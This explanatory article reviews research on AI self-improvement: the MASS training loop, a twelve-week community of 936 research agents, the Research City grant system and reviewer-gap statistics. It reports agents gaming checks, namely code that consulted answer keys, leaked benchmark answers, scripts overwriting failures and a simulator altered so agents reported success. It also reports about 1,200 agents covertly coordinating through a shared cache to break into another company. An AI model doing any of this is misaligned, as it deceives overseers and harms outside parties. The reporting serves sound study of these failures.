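The tasks and this way of revising workflows come from the same team's earlier paper, *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which the model's weights never changed. MASS adds an outer loop that updates them. For each task, the model runs its best workflow 18 times. The reviewer compares the results in a tournament and ranks them by Bradley-Terry score. MASS trains the model on the top 15 runs and uses the sixteenth to help choose which saved version of the trained model to keep.

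The researchers set aside nine tasks for training. On one, the search found no workflow that beat the starting point, and on another, one of the selected runs stopped early. That left 119 runs from eight tasks. Training took about 19 hours on six processors, not counting the time spent searching for workflows and running the teams, which was much longer.

Before training, the researchers removed the workflow from the coordinator's prompt. If x is the task, w the workflow and y the record of a team's work, the old model produced its examples from

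p_old(y | x, w),

and training raised the probability of the best examples under

p_new(y | x).

The new model therefore learned to act as the old one had with pages of instructions, even when it was given only the task. It then served as the worker, reviewer and designer in the next cycle, although it had trained only on doing the tasks.

In the charity's case, 18 teams would write the air-filter proposal, and the model would train on the 15 versions that its own reviewer rated highest. If it were assigned the school-meals proposal the next day, it might call in a statistician agent without being told to. But if the reviewer had overlooked that some proposals included too few classrooms, the model would also train on those.

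### A workflow for a finance task

One of the tasks is to write a program that uses public economic data to predict the returns of a share index over the next 1 to 20 days, then simulates trading on the predictions. The best workflow changed in rounds 1, 8 and 10 of the eleven rounds of search. The last version has a coordinator and six specialists that collect data, prepare the inputs for the model, build the model, simulate trading, audit the results and write the report.

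Most of the workflow's detail concerns what the agents pass to one another. The data agent, for example, must return the boundaries of the training, validation and test periods, confirm that they don't overlap and state how much data is missing. The auditor looks for suspicious numbers, such as two different measures of correlation with exactly the same value. When a check fails, the coordinator sends the job back to the agent responsible, with a description of the fault and a narrower assignment. If the simulated strategy hardly ever trades, the modelling agent must adjust the trading thresholds before the simulation runs again.

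Many of these checks are sensible, but some could produce false results. Under the workflow, the modelling agent retunes its model and runs it again if the predictions correlate negatively with returns, and the checklist includes a positive correlation outside the training period. Adjusting a model until it does well on test data makes the test worthless. The best workflow for a pharmacy task requires the finished predictor to score at least 0.80 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, although the task sets no such threshold. Lee and colleagues warn that the designer's thresholds are not validated scientific criteria. The reviewer still preferred the work these workflows produced.

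### Results on the research tasks

To measure progress, the researchers gave the original and trained models only the task, without a workflow. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the results, each judging every pair three times. The loop did not use these verdicts. On three tasks held out from training, one from each field, the trained model's win rate against the original was 53.9 per cent after one cycle and 69.9 per cent after two.

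After one cycle, the model won 97 of 180 verdicts (54 per cent), hardly better than a draw. These verdicts cover only 30 pairs of outputs, and the six verdicts on each pair are far from independent. If each pair counts once, the standard error is about nine percentage points. The model won 68 per cent of verdicts on the robotics task, but only 48 per cent on the finance task and 45 per cent on the pharmacy task.

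The result after two cycles is about two standard errors above a draw, which is reasonable evidence of improvement on these three tasks. The first comparison also put the trained model at a disadvantage on two of the three tasks, because the researchers chose only runs of the original model that had finished properly but still counted runs in which the trained model got stuck in a loop.

The twice-trained model beat the once-trained one 60.8 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues describe the gains as increasing because this step is larger than the first, but the difference is only seven points, well within the margin of error. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey from the week before, concludes that existing systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at producing them, but have not shown reliably accelerating improvement. Two cycles of MASS are too few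 to change that conclusion.

### Scores on public benchmarks

The researchers also tested the three versions of the model on six public benchmarks, again without a workflow. In MLR-Bench and AstaBench, an agent carries out machine-learning research and writes it up. DSBench consists of data-modelling competitions, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks.

| Benchmark | Original | One cycle | Two cycles |
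|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench, tasks completed | 28.8% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
| MLR-Bench, score from 0 to 10 | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench, share of checklist met | 5.3% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| DSBench, where 1 matches the best human entry | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, tasks passed | 37.5% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, tasks passed | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |

MLR-Bench shows the largest rise, but only because the trained model finished more papers. A missing paper scores zero. The original model delivered 31 of 60 papers, and the twice-trained model delivered 50, but the average score of delivered papers fell slightly, from 3.07 to 2.88. If the extra papers had been as good as the original model's, the overall score would have risen to 50/60 × 3.07, or 2.56, instead of 2.40. On AstaBench, the number of delivered reports also rose, from 60 to 91 of 120 after two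 cycles, while their average score fell from 10.5 to 8.8 per cent of the checklist.

The training didn't necessarily make papers worse, since the extra papers may come from harder tasks that the original model had failed to finish. Finishing more papers is also an improvement.

The strength of the evidence for a gain on MLR-Bench depends on the statistical test. Lee and colleagues ran the same 12 tasks five times, and comparing the five averages gives a p-value of 0.005, which would normally count as strong evidence of a difference. But scores rose on eight tasks, fell on three and tied on one, and a test based on those counts gives a p-value of 0.23, which is weak evidence. Repeating the tasks shows how reliable the result is for those 12, but not whether it extends to other kinds of research. The researchers accept that they have not established a consistent gain across research tasks.

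They also report that the twice-trained model scored 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per output token on the four research benchmarks (the first four in the table). This ratio reflects both higher scores and lower token use. The MLR-Bench score rose by half, which could explain most or all of the gain there. The DSBench score rose by only 2 per cent, so the model must have used over 10 per cent fewer tokens on that benchmark.

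The drops on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified are small enough to be due to chance, but the training showed no sign of helping with these more tightly specified tasks, where hidden tests determine success.

### How much the model had to learn

The clearest change was in how often the model worked as a team. Given only a task, the original model delegated work to another agent in 1 of 110 runs. The trained model did so in 48 runs after one cycle and 87 after two. Runs in which one agent read another agent's finished code also rose, from 1 to 42 and then to 83.

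The original model could already delegate, and did so in every run when the researchers told it to choose three to six specialists and work as a team. When both models received this instruction, the once-trained model beat the original only 53.5 per cent of the time across 11 tasks, compared with 62.4 per cent when neither received it. Much of the first cycle's gain therefore seems to come from training the model to use a skill it already had. A user could have got part of that gain by adding a paragraph to the original model's prompt. The researchers report this comparison only for the first cycle, so the second may have added something more.

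Delegation can't explain the gains on MLR-Bench, where none of the 180 runs used it. Perhaps training on finished projects taught the model to finish its own, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The training also captured only part of what the teams could do. The model trained once won 17.3 per cent of verdicts against the highest-ranked team runs, which had used a written workflow. This is a hard comparison because those runs were selected, but giving the model a workflow would probably still produce the best result.

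Some of the teams' advantage came from the researchers, who gave every team run a fixed page of rules along with the workflow. The rules required the coordinator to use real agents instead of acting out all the roles itself, to give each agent one small job, and to check each report before building on it. Lee and colleagues compared team runs that had these rules with single-agent runs that had the same workflow but no rules. The outside judges preferred the team's output 87 per cent of the time. The rules don't explain all of that preference, because the team runs were also much longer on average and had to meet an extra condition for selection. But the model may have learned a good deal from rules it did not discover itself.

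### Did the model become a better designer?

The first section described a fair test of recursion, in which an old and a new improvement mechanism start from the same system. MASS includes something close to it. The researchers took the workflows that the once-trained model had designed and had the original model carry them out. The outside judges compared the results over 11 rounds of search and 12 tasks:

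| First system | Second system | First system's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, trained model's workflows | Original model, its own workflows | 80% |
| Original model, trained model's workflows | Original model, its own workflows | 64% |
| Original model, trained model's workflows | Original model, no workflow | 63% |
| Trained model, trained model's workflows | Original model, trained model's workflows | 71% |

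The 64 per cent figure matters most because the same model did the work on both sides of the comparison, so only the workflows differed. It is good evidence that training on finished projects also improved the design of workflows. But the trained model had better feedback while designing them, since it was also the reviewer and its teams produced the results under review. The improvement therefore came from design, teamwork and review together, and we don't know how much came from the model's skill at design.

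The original model's own workflows, averaged over the whole search, were probably about as good as no workflow at all. In the table, both lost to the trained model's workflows by almost the same margin.

Yet in a longer search of 20 rounds, the original model won all six outside verdicts in at least one round on 11 of the 12 tasks. Luck could account for many of these wins. If a team had a one-in-ten chance of winning unanimously by luck in each round, it would do so at least once in 20 rounds on 88 per cent of tasks. Results also varied greatly between runs. One workflow won all six verdicts in round 16 and, unchanged, lost all six in round 17, when the agent got stuck rereading the same log file. MASS makes a workflow the new best after a single win, so it may sometimes keep a lucky one.

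Lee and colleagues replaced parts of the loop with the stronger GPT-5.5 to find out what slowed the search. Replacing only the reviewer helped a little, while replacing both the reviewer and the designer produced successful workflows much sooner. They conclude that the designer limits the speed of improvement more than the reviewer does. This is plausible, but they never replaced the designer alone, and a strong designer may need a strong reviewer's comments to make good revisions. The size of a change to the workflow also barely predicted whether the next result would be better, so small edits were no safer than large ones.

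### Why team transcripts might teach more

A single agent's transcript of a large project can run to tens of thousands of tokens and mixes planning, coding and fault-finding. A team's transcripts separate these jobs, with the coordinator dividing a task into small assignments and each worker completing one. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from these shorter, clearer problems.

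For comparison, other copies of the original model were trained on transcripts of single agents. The best of these beat the original 64.0 per cent of the time on five tasks, after processing 42 million tokens of training text. The copy trained on MASS's 119 team runs reached 68.3 per cent after 28.8 million tokens, 31 per cent fewer.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teamwork. The team-trained model had examples from eight tasks, while the others had examples from only four. Its examples were probably better too. In a separate comparison, outside judges preferred teams' output to single agents' 85 per cent of the time, though the teams wrote about 2.4 times as many tokens. Among ten pairs of similar length, the judges still favoured the teams in 80 per cent of verdicts. So the model may have learned more because its examples were better, regardless of whether a team produced them.

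The token count also leaves out the tokens used to produce the examples and search for workflows. Four of the five test tasks were ones the models had trained on. On the fifth, the team-trained model won 48.3 per cent of verdicts against the original model, the same as a model trained on 78 single-agent runs. Team transcripts may teach a model familiar tasks more efficiently, but they showed no advantage on the unfamiliar task in this test.

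A second idea about the teams concerns their hand-offs. The researchers measured how closely the text of each part of a workflow was tied to its task. They converted the texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then estimated the mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another:

I = -½ Σ log(1 - κ_j²).

Each κ_j is a correlation between the numbers for a workflow component and those for the task description. A correlation of zero adds nothing to the sum, while one of 0.9 adds about 0.83.

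Between rounds 3 and 11, roles and instructions became more generic. The estimate for roles fell from 1.26 to 1.09, and for instructions from 2.56 to 2.36. The estimate for what agents must hand back rose from 2.99 to 3.29, and for the order of calls from 5.23 to 6.22. In the finance workflow, for example, almost any project could use a "data specialist", but only a forecasting project needs one to hand back the boundaries of its test period. The team's earlier paper reports a similar shift in workflows revised for Claude models on 30 tasks.

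This suggests that the charity should spend less time describing the ideal statistician and more on what the statistician must give the writer, such as a sample size, the effect assumed in calculating it and an allowance for schools that drop out. But the evidence for this advice is thin. The measurements cover only eight or nine tasks at a time and describe the written workflows, not the messages the agents sent. No experiment changed the hand-offs alone to see whether the work improved.

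### What the outside judges can miss

The model's work earned higher ratings, and its verdicts as a reviewer also agreed more often with those of the outside judges. They matched 73 per cent of the time at first, 91 per cent after one cycle and 93 per cent after two, even though the model never trained on reviewing. But the outside judges are also language models. If they favour reports that look thorough over sound ones, a reviewer could agree with them more often without getting better at recognising sound research.

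One run on the held-out robotics task shows how this can happen. The agents had to build a simulation in which a robot uses tools, and their tests of pushing and pulling a lever kept failing. After a change that the trained model requested, the simulator moved objects straight towards their goals without simulating the forces on them, and the agents reported success on every type of task. The judges preferred this work to the original model's in five of six verdicts. The trained model's final report in another run was more honest, and disclosed that its learned method for planning a robot's path searched about five times as many positions as a simple rule of thumb.

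Mistakes of this kind can also enter the training data. In one finance run used for training, the auditor noticed that some inputs contained information from the period the program was supposed to predict. The coordinator sent the work back, and another agent removed those inputs. A model should learn this sort of correction. But the first check in the same run counted missing values as a pass, so the model also trained on a faulty test.

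Lee and colleagues do not report a blind comparison of the outputs by researchers in finance, pharmacy and robotics. These researchers could compare a sample without knowing which model produced each output, as human judges did for the revised papers in APRES. That would show whether the 69.9 per cent reflects better research.

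## What happened when 936 agents wrote and reviewed research for twelve weeks?

The agents were good at finding errors when they could run the code, but they often misread their own results and seldom produced anything new. They worked from mid-August to November 2026 as a kind of scientific community, with its own preprint server and eventually its own journal. They shared what they learned through papers, messages and reviews, whereas MASS tried to build a team's good habits into a model's weights.

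### How the community worked

The company alphaXiv, which runs a platform for discussing scientific papers, organised the experiment with MIT, Stanford, ETH Zurich and many other institutions. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall led it and published the results in November as *A Society of AI Scientists*. Schmidgall had worked on AgentRxiv, a much smaller forerunner.

The study grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35, according to *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, a newsletter article about it (Maier, 2026). Each laboratory was a human team running its own set of agents. The humans set up the hardware, fixed the budgets and chose the research topics. Under the rules, the agents were responsible for coding, debugging and editing. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

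The agents read the literature, formed hypotheses, ran experiments and posted their results on the server. Their 936 studies ranged from machine learning to solar physics and checks of medical research, according to the Hebrew news report *936 סוכני בינה מלאכותית ניהלו קהילה מדעית משלהם במשך שלושה חודשים* (בליזובסקי, 2026). They also exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created.

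Each study came with its code and data. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files behind them, so a reader could find the file for a reported accuracy, for example, and recompute it. Most of the experiments trained or examined language models with at most 14 billion parameters, small enough that other agents could check a result by rerunning the code. The agents could choose what to investigate within their topics, but much of their evidence was unusually easy to check.

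### What the agents corrected

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. They made 32 corrections in all, often within hours of announcing a result. This is a good sign, though the count can't include errors that every agent missed.

Incentives probably helped. Once negative results earned as much credit as positive ones, other agents cited both equally often. Only 22.6 per cent of all studies, or about 210, reported support for their main hypothesis.

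Agents also audited studies by recomputing the headline findings from the saved output files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. An audit like this catches invented numbers and faulty arithmetic. But if an experiment accidentally gives a model the answers, the output file will contain the inflated score, and the audit will reproduce it.

An accident led the agents to a better way of checking research, which was to read the code. In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, with an agent as editor and a panel of referees that read only the text of each submission. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model costs, less than four cents each. When it temporarily ran out of credit, the referees stopped work and the editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead.

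Within 15 minutes, it had found a gap between the code and the claims in all three. In the first, a program that was meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In the second, the prompt gave the model the functions it was meant to discover. The third contained a script that overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer.

A hundred seconds after the editor sent out a warning, another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, the reported accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 per cent, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

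The author could presumably have run the same check before submitting, but it did so only after the editor described the problem. This is a clear case of one agent's feedback quickly correcting another's work, but it is only one case, and the correction removed a false finding without replacing it with a true one.

Three faulty submissions are too few to show how common such problems were, but a separate study suggests that they are widespread in research by agents. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that 114 of the 135 AI-generated papers assessed had integrity defects. Only three of the nine agents tested produced any paper that passed the integrity review.

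### How much is a referee's objection worth?

The journal referees' text-only reviews were far less useful than the editor's reading of the code. In one test, the referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 drafts, but they also wrongly raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

To see how much such an objection should change an editor's mind, divide the hit rate by the false-alarm rate. Statisticians call the result the likelihood ratio:

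(11/16) / (10/16) = 1.1.

Suppose the editor thinks a draft has a 50 per cent chance of being flawed. An objection from the referees raises that to about 52 per cent (odds of 1.1:1). If they don't object, it falls only to about 45 per cent, because they passed 5 of the broken drafts and 6 of the corrected ones.

At this accuracy, about 23 independent referees would all have to object before the editor could be 90 per cent sure of a flaw. Each objection from the actual referees would add less evidence, because many agents ran on the same families of models and shared their blind spots.

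The test also gives a realistic accuracy for the editor in the earlier model of repair and damage. If an editor compares a broken draft with its corrected version, picks the one that drew no objection, and chooses at random when the referees treated both alike, it would pick the corrected version about 53 per cent of the time. With that model's repair and damage rates, the share of sound drafts would settle at 77 per cent, compared with 75 per cent without an editor and 92 per cent with one that is right 80 per cent of the time.

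Sixteen pairs are a small sample, so the referees' true accuracy could be noticeably better or worse. They may have failed because the corrected versions disclosed the limitation and the referees objected to it. In the editor's words, they "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Authors therefore had little to gain from admitting a weakness, since doing so drew almost as many objections as hiding it.

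Maier also reports that 21 different set-ups for text-only judging all failed a simple sanity check that used text with scrambled words.

A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' deposited data. The paper's headline conclusion was overturned for 77 of the 156 major criticisms (49 per cent) and 24 of the 120 minor ones (20 per cent).

The referees were evidently much better at suggesting what might be wrong than at judging whether it was. Their division of criticisms into major and minor was somewhat informative, but an editor who followed up only the major ones would have missed 24 of the 101 that proved fatal. Those 101 criticisms don't mean that 101 studies were wrong, because several may have concerned the same study. Somebody also had to decide what each script should test and what would count as overturning a conclusion.

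The charity could check parts of its air-filter proposal in the same way. If the reviewer says that forty classrooms are too few, a script can simulate the study thousands of times and count how often the simulated study detects an effect of a given size. But a script can't check the reviewer's claim that schools would rather spend the money on teaching assistants.

### Mistakes in interpretation

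The agents often drew the wrong conclusion from correct numbers. In 68 per cent of the 552 abstracts that reported null results, they treated a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect. This mistake is serious because most of the community's studies didn't confirm their main hypothesis.

Suppose the charity carries out its study and air filters really do reduce absences, but the study has only a 30 per cent chance of detecting the reduction. It will then find nothing significant 70 per cent of the time. If the filters do nothing, it will find nothing significant 95 per cent of the time, using the conventional threshold. Somebody who began with even odds should therefore put the probability that the filters do nothing at

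0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) = 0.58.

The failed study should raise the probability that air filters have no effect only from 50 to 58 per cent. A larger study with a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect would raise it to about 90 per cent if it also found none. It might be reasonable to write "air filters have no effect" in an abstract after the larger study, but not after the smaller one.

Kirgis and colleagues quote a review by one of the human experts in the CRUX evaluation, who made a similar complaint about the tables agent. The agent had concluded from a few failed signals that none could work, which the expert called "a huge leap" and compared to proof by example.

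Agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. One agent plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a program sends requests too quickly, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Checking the plot against the saved files would not have caught the mistake, because the files contained those errors.

The journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. That figure may be too high, because the journal's referees often objected to papers that had already been corrected. The count of misread null results is more convincing because it is more specific.

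### The blinded comparison with human papers

The researchers compared 202 of the agents' studies with matched preprints that humans posted in the same months. Two Gemini models, given no information about the authors, rated the full texts on a ten-point scale.

| Quality | Agents' average lead over humans, in points |
|---|---|
| Claims that match the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
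| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall advantage in rigor over the human preprints came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured pipeline for replicating research. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human preprints, but the difference was not significant. These results qualify the description in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) of the agents' research as more rigorous than humans'.

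An average can hide this. Suppose half of the agents' papers came from the first laboratory and scored two points above the human papers, while the other half came from the other 34 laboratories and scored 0.2 points below. The agents would lead by 0.9 points on average even though only one of the 35 laboratories had a lead.

A replication carefully tests someone else's claim, so it should score well on rigour and reproducibility and less well on novelty. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the first laboratory's pipeline than for the benefits of bringing hundreds of agents together. It also compares laboratories rather than early and late papers, so it can't show whether the agents' work improved over the twelve weeks.

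The high score for careful claims is hard to reconcile with the misread null results. Perhaps the human preprints overclaimed even more. The judges may also have given high scores for cautious wording even when the conclusion was wrong. Most of the agents ran on Claude and the judges ran on Gemini, which reduces the risk of bias towards a model's own family, but models from both families may be biased towards thorough, heavily qualified prose.

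There is independent evidence against trusting automated judges on their own. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Automated judges, including leading language models, agreed only weakly with the scientists. These ratings were of ideas rather than finished studies, and automated judges may do better when they can read a full paper. But the claim that agents write more rigorous papers still needs blind ratings by human researchers, which others could collect using the public archive of papers, code, data, reviews and chat logs.

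### How much was new?

A second comparison found a much larger gap in novelty. The researchers compared the agents' 125 core studies on continual learning, their most popular subject, with 166 human papers accepted at major conferences in 2025 and 2026. Continual learning is the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones.

Ninety per cent of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20 per cent of the agents' studies. Seventy-six per cent of the human papers presented a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11 per cent of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built. When agents and humans had asked the same question, only the humans turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others in the field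 could use.

The comparison favours the humans, because conferences select for novelty and nobody had filtered the agents' studies in the same way. But selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If the conferences accepted a third of submissions, about the rate at ICLR in earlier years, 30 per cent of all human submissions would contain new contributions and about 25 per cent would contain successful fixes, even on the extremely unfavourable assumption that no rejected paper introduced anything new. Both figures are higher than the agents'.

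Human choices may have contributed to the agents' low score. People set the topics and budgets, and equal credit for negative results gave the agents less reason to try the harder job of inventing a solution. A laboratory that requested and rewarded new methods might get more of them. Still, the result agrees with what most respondents to a survey by Kirgis and colleagues had predicted, which was that agents' papers would fall short because agents lacked creativity and judgement.

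The agents also showed little sign of building on one another's findings. When one study leads to a second and the second to a third, their citations form a chain. The chains in this community were no deeper than a random baseline would predict. One might have expected some deep chains even in only twelve weeks, because agents can finish a study far faster than people can.

More sharing did not always help. In controlled trials, showing agents one another's scores made them crowd around an early leader instead of exploring. Park and colleagues' teams also shared scores and did better than separate agents, but each member had to try something different. This suggests that the effect of a scoreboard depends heavily on the rules that accompany it. The next section covers other evidence of lost variety.

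### Competing for grants

Two other projects from the autumn of 2026 try to design such rules deliberately. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026), from the company Transformer Lab, mainly proposes making agents compete for computing time much as scientists compete for grants. The researchers argue that a large population of agents will organise itself whether or not anybody plans it. Their example is an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations turned a shared software cache into a message board and used it to coordinate a break-in at another company, Hugging Face.

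The basic unit of their system, Research City, is the principal investigator, a persistent agent with its own memory, research style and tolerance for risk. Principal investigators belong to laboratories. Funding goes through four steps:

1. A person, called the mayor, announces a call for proposals with a topic, a budget and a deadline.
2. Each principal investigator in the invited laboratories decides whether to write a proposal or to decline and explain why.
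3. Three judges score every proposal separately. One asks whether the method supports the claim, one whether the work is worth its cost, and one whether it is a bet worth taking.
4. The highest-ranked proposals receive computing credit, and a principal investigator with a grant directs a group of around a hundred agents to do the work.

The mayor controls the calls, the invitations, the instructions to the judges and the total credit, but never tells a principal investigator what to study.

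Several features address problems seen in the alphaXiv experiment. Some principal investigators are "mavericks", who favour risky work, and others are "followers", who extend promising results. The agents present their findings at periodic conferences, which gives different approaches time to develop before everybody sees which is ahead. "Skeptics" apply for credit to replicate or refute other agents' results, and they can't exchange messages with the agents they are checking.

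Asaria and colleagues prefer rules that the software enforces over instructions that agents can ignore. They cite a study of simulated markets in which enforced rules cut severe collusion between agents from 50 per cent of runs to 5.6 per cent, while a written ban produced no reliable improvement.

About ten thousand agents in total have done research in Research City. Its laboratories filed around 150 proposals in the first few calls, and a few tens of these became projects. The judge that rated proposals for boldness gave scores about 12 points lower, out of 100, than the other two judges. Either the proposals weren't bold or the judge was too harsh. Rescoring the same proposals with different instructions for that judge could show which.

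The first call was for better ways to pretrain language models and did not specify a technique. The laboratories settled on "growth", building a large model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch. An early project found a small gain but left unresolved whether the computing used to train the small model should count against it. Another laboratory then proposed to rebuild the whole experiment and count that computing in the grown model's total. It reported that growth reached the same quality with about 30 per cent less computing.

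That would be a valuable saving. The gap between the two methods was nearly a hundred times larger than the differences among three training runs from scratch, so an unlucky starting point probably doesn't explain the result. But the laboratory had also rebuilt the training data, and its baseline differed considerably from the earlier paper's. Other laboratories tested the claim without exchanging messages and disagreed about it, so the mayor opened a new call to settle the question. The papers have not yet had outside review.

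Funding for independent tests exposed the disagreement, which is to the system's credit. It is still unknown whether the grant system itself helped, because Asaria and colleagues have not compared it with an unorganised population or a central planner using the same amount of computing, though they built it to allow this comparison. Its funding judges are also language models that read text, and the Journal of Agent Research gives good reason to doubt their verdicts.

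Some problems have already appeared. One small call for proposals drew nearly a hundred, because writing one takes an agent very little effort. In one funded project, an agent found another laboratory's experiment on the shared computers, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited the results. The rule against exchanging messages didn't prevent this, because it didn't cover the shared computers.

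A future call could ask the agents to design better researchers, judges or funding rules. The community would then be improving its own method of improvement, which is the recursive case. The researchers have not tried this. They note that agents could rewrite any text in the system, including the calls and the judges' instructions, but could not increase the pool of computing credit. The researchers therefore regard that pool as the natural point of human control.

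### Earning the right to publish

MoltJournal, which Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam created in November 2026, takes a different approach to the large number of easily produced submissions. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes it as a preprint server for agents where software, rather than an editor-in-chief, enforces five rules on how the agents publish and review one another's papers. To publish, an agent needs credits, which it can earn only by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate. Where possible, a paper's reviewers come from different model families. Every submission, review and decision goes into a log that anyone can download.

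Mixed panels should help with the blind spots that copies of one model share, though models from different companies can still make the same mistake. Requiring reviews in return for publication also makes agents do some work for each paper they publish. But the Journal of Agent Research could already buy a review for less than four cents, and its problem was that the reviews didn't separate good papers from bad ones. An agent that needs credits may learn to write whatever reviews the editor will accept. MoltJournal could reduce that risk by giving extra credit for reviews that include a working test of the paper's main claim.

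## Why do the gains level off?

A group of agents can stop improving because its reviewers miss the same faults as its writers, or because extra reviewers repeat one another's mistakes. Its ideas can also become too alike, or the improvement loop can have a poor starting point or the wrong evidence. Researchers have tested remedies for all of these problems, and some helped, though mostly on tasks with known answers. As discussed earlier, gains can also level off because review eventually spoils as many drafts as it repairs, and because a search that keeps no archive tends to stall.

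### Reviewers that know no more than the writers

Suppose the charity's group writes 100 proposals and 60 of them are sound. Another 30 have too few classrooms, which the reviewer can spot. The last 10 wrongly assume that few schools already own air filters, and the reviewer makes the same mistake. The reviewer rejects the 30, so 60 of the remaining 70 (86 per cent) are sound. If the model trains on those 70 and learns to write others just like them, about 86 of its next 100 proposals will be sound. But the reviewer will approve all 100, so another round of training will change nothing.

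The generation-verification gap measures how much better a model is at judging work than at producing it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it as the gain from filtering a model's work by the model's own judgements:

gap = average quality of the work it keeps − average quality of all its work.

In the example, the gap is 26 points in the first round and zero in the second.

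Song and colleagues measured the gap on questions with known answers. Each model answered every question 128 times and marked its own answers. They then trained four Qwen models on the answers the models had approved, and repeated the process. The gap on school mathematics fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly for large models as for small ones.

The size of the gap depended on the task. Checking a completed sudoku is easier than completing one. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy by 17.0 points, from 8.8 per cent. Smaller models gained nothing, probably because they couldn't check a grid reliably either. On trivia questions, filtering added less than one point for every model. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either has the relevant fact or doesn't, so checking adds little.

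In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight small open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise each fact before they could recall it, and further training usually closed the gap. A reviewer may therefore help on subjects that the model's training data covers a little, but not on those it covers thoroughly or not at all. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash followed the same pattern when asked about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers.

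When the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new one, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. If the ventilation standard for schools had recently changed, the charity's reviewer might approve a proposal that used either version.

Research proposals also require judgement that is harder to measure. Davidson and colleagues note that models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it, so a group may judge prose better than it writes it. But Yang and colleagues describe doubts in recent work about whether models are reliably better at picking out their own good answers than at giving a good answer the first time. According to Wen, unaided self-correction is still somewhat useful when a model rechecks explicit requirements, but less so when it reconsiders open-ended reasoning. The charity's reviewer should therefore be more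 useful for enforcing a page limit than for deciding whether the study is worth doing.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, propose a formula for how the gap shrinks. They assume that the gap drives improvement and that a model gets better at producing answers faster than it gets better at judging them. The gap after t rounds of training is then approximately

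G(t) = d·exp(−ct) + G_final,

where d is the part of the gap that training can close, c is the speed at which it closes, and G_final is what remains. If each round closed 60 per cent of a 26-point gap and nothing remained at the end, the gap would be 10.4 points after one round, 4.2 after two and 1.7 after three.

Several models followed curves of this shape. However, Sun and colleagues mainly measured how uncertain the models were about their answers, and a model can become more certain of a wrong answer. So the formula describes how a loop slows down better than how good the final work is.

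The best-tested remedy is a better source of judgement. When Song and colleagues used one model to check another's answers, the gap grew with the size of the checking model. Combining different ways of checking also helped. The largest Qwen-2 model gained 2.5 points from its best single method and 3.7 when an answer had to pass all three. Sun and colleagues found that limited help from an outside verifier raised the level at which improvement stopped, and that the timing of the help made little difference. If this holds for proposals, consulting its statistician should help the charity about as much late in the process as early.

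### Reviewers that share mistakes

The charity could also add more reviewers, but they help less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose n reviewers each give a mark, their errors all have variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of the error in their average mark is

v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

With independent reviewers it would be v/n, so n correlated reviewers are worth only

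n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Ten reviewers with r = 0.5 are worth about 1.8, and even a thousand would be worth slightly less than two.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, while five judges would have been equivalent to 2.0.

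The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, but would have been right about 94 per cent of the time if the judges had made their errors independently. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9 per cent of items. The best single judge scored 71.8 per cent, and on three other test sets the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

Panels can still be useful, because a group without an answer key doesn't know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged about 67.5 per cent, so the panel did better than a randomly chosen judge would have, but it protected against errors far less than one would expect from nine opinions.

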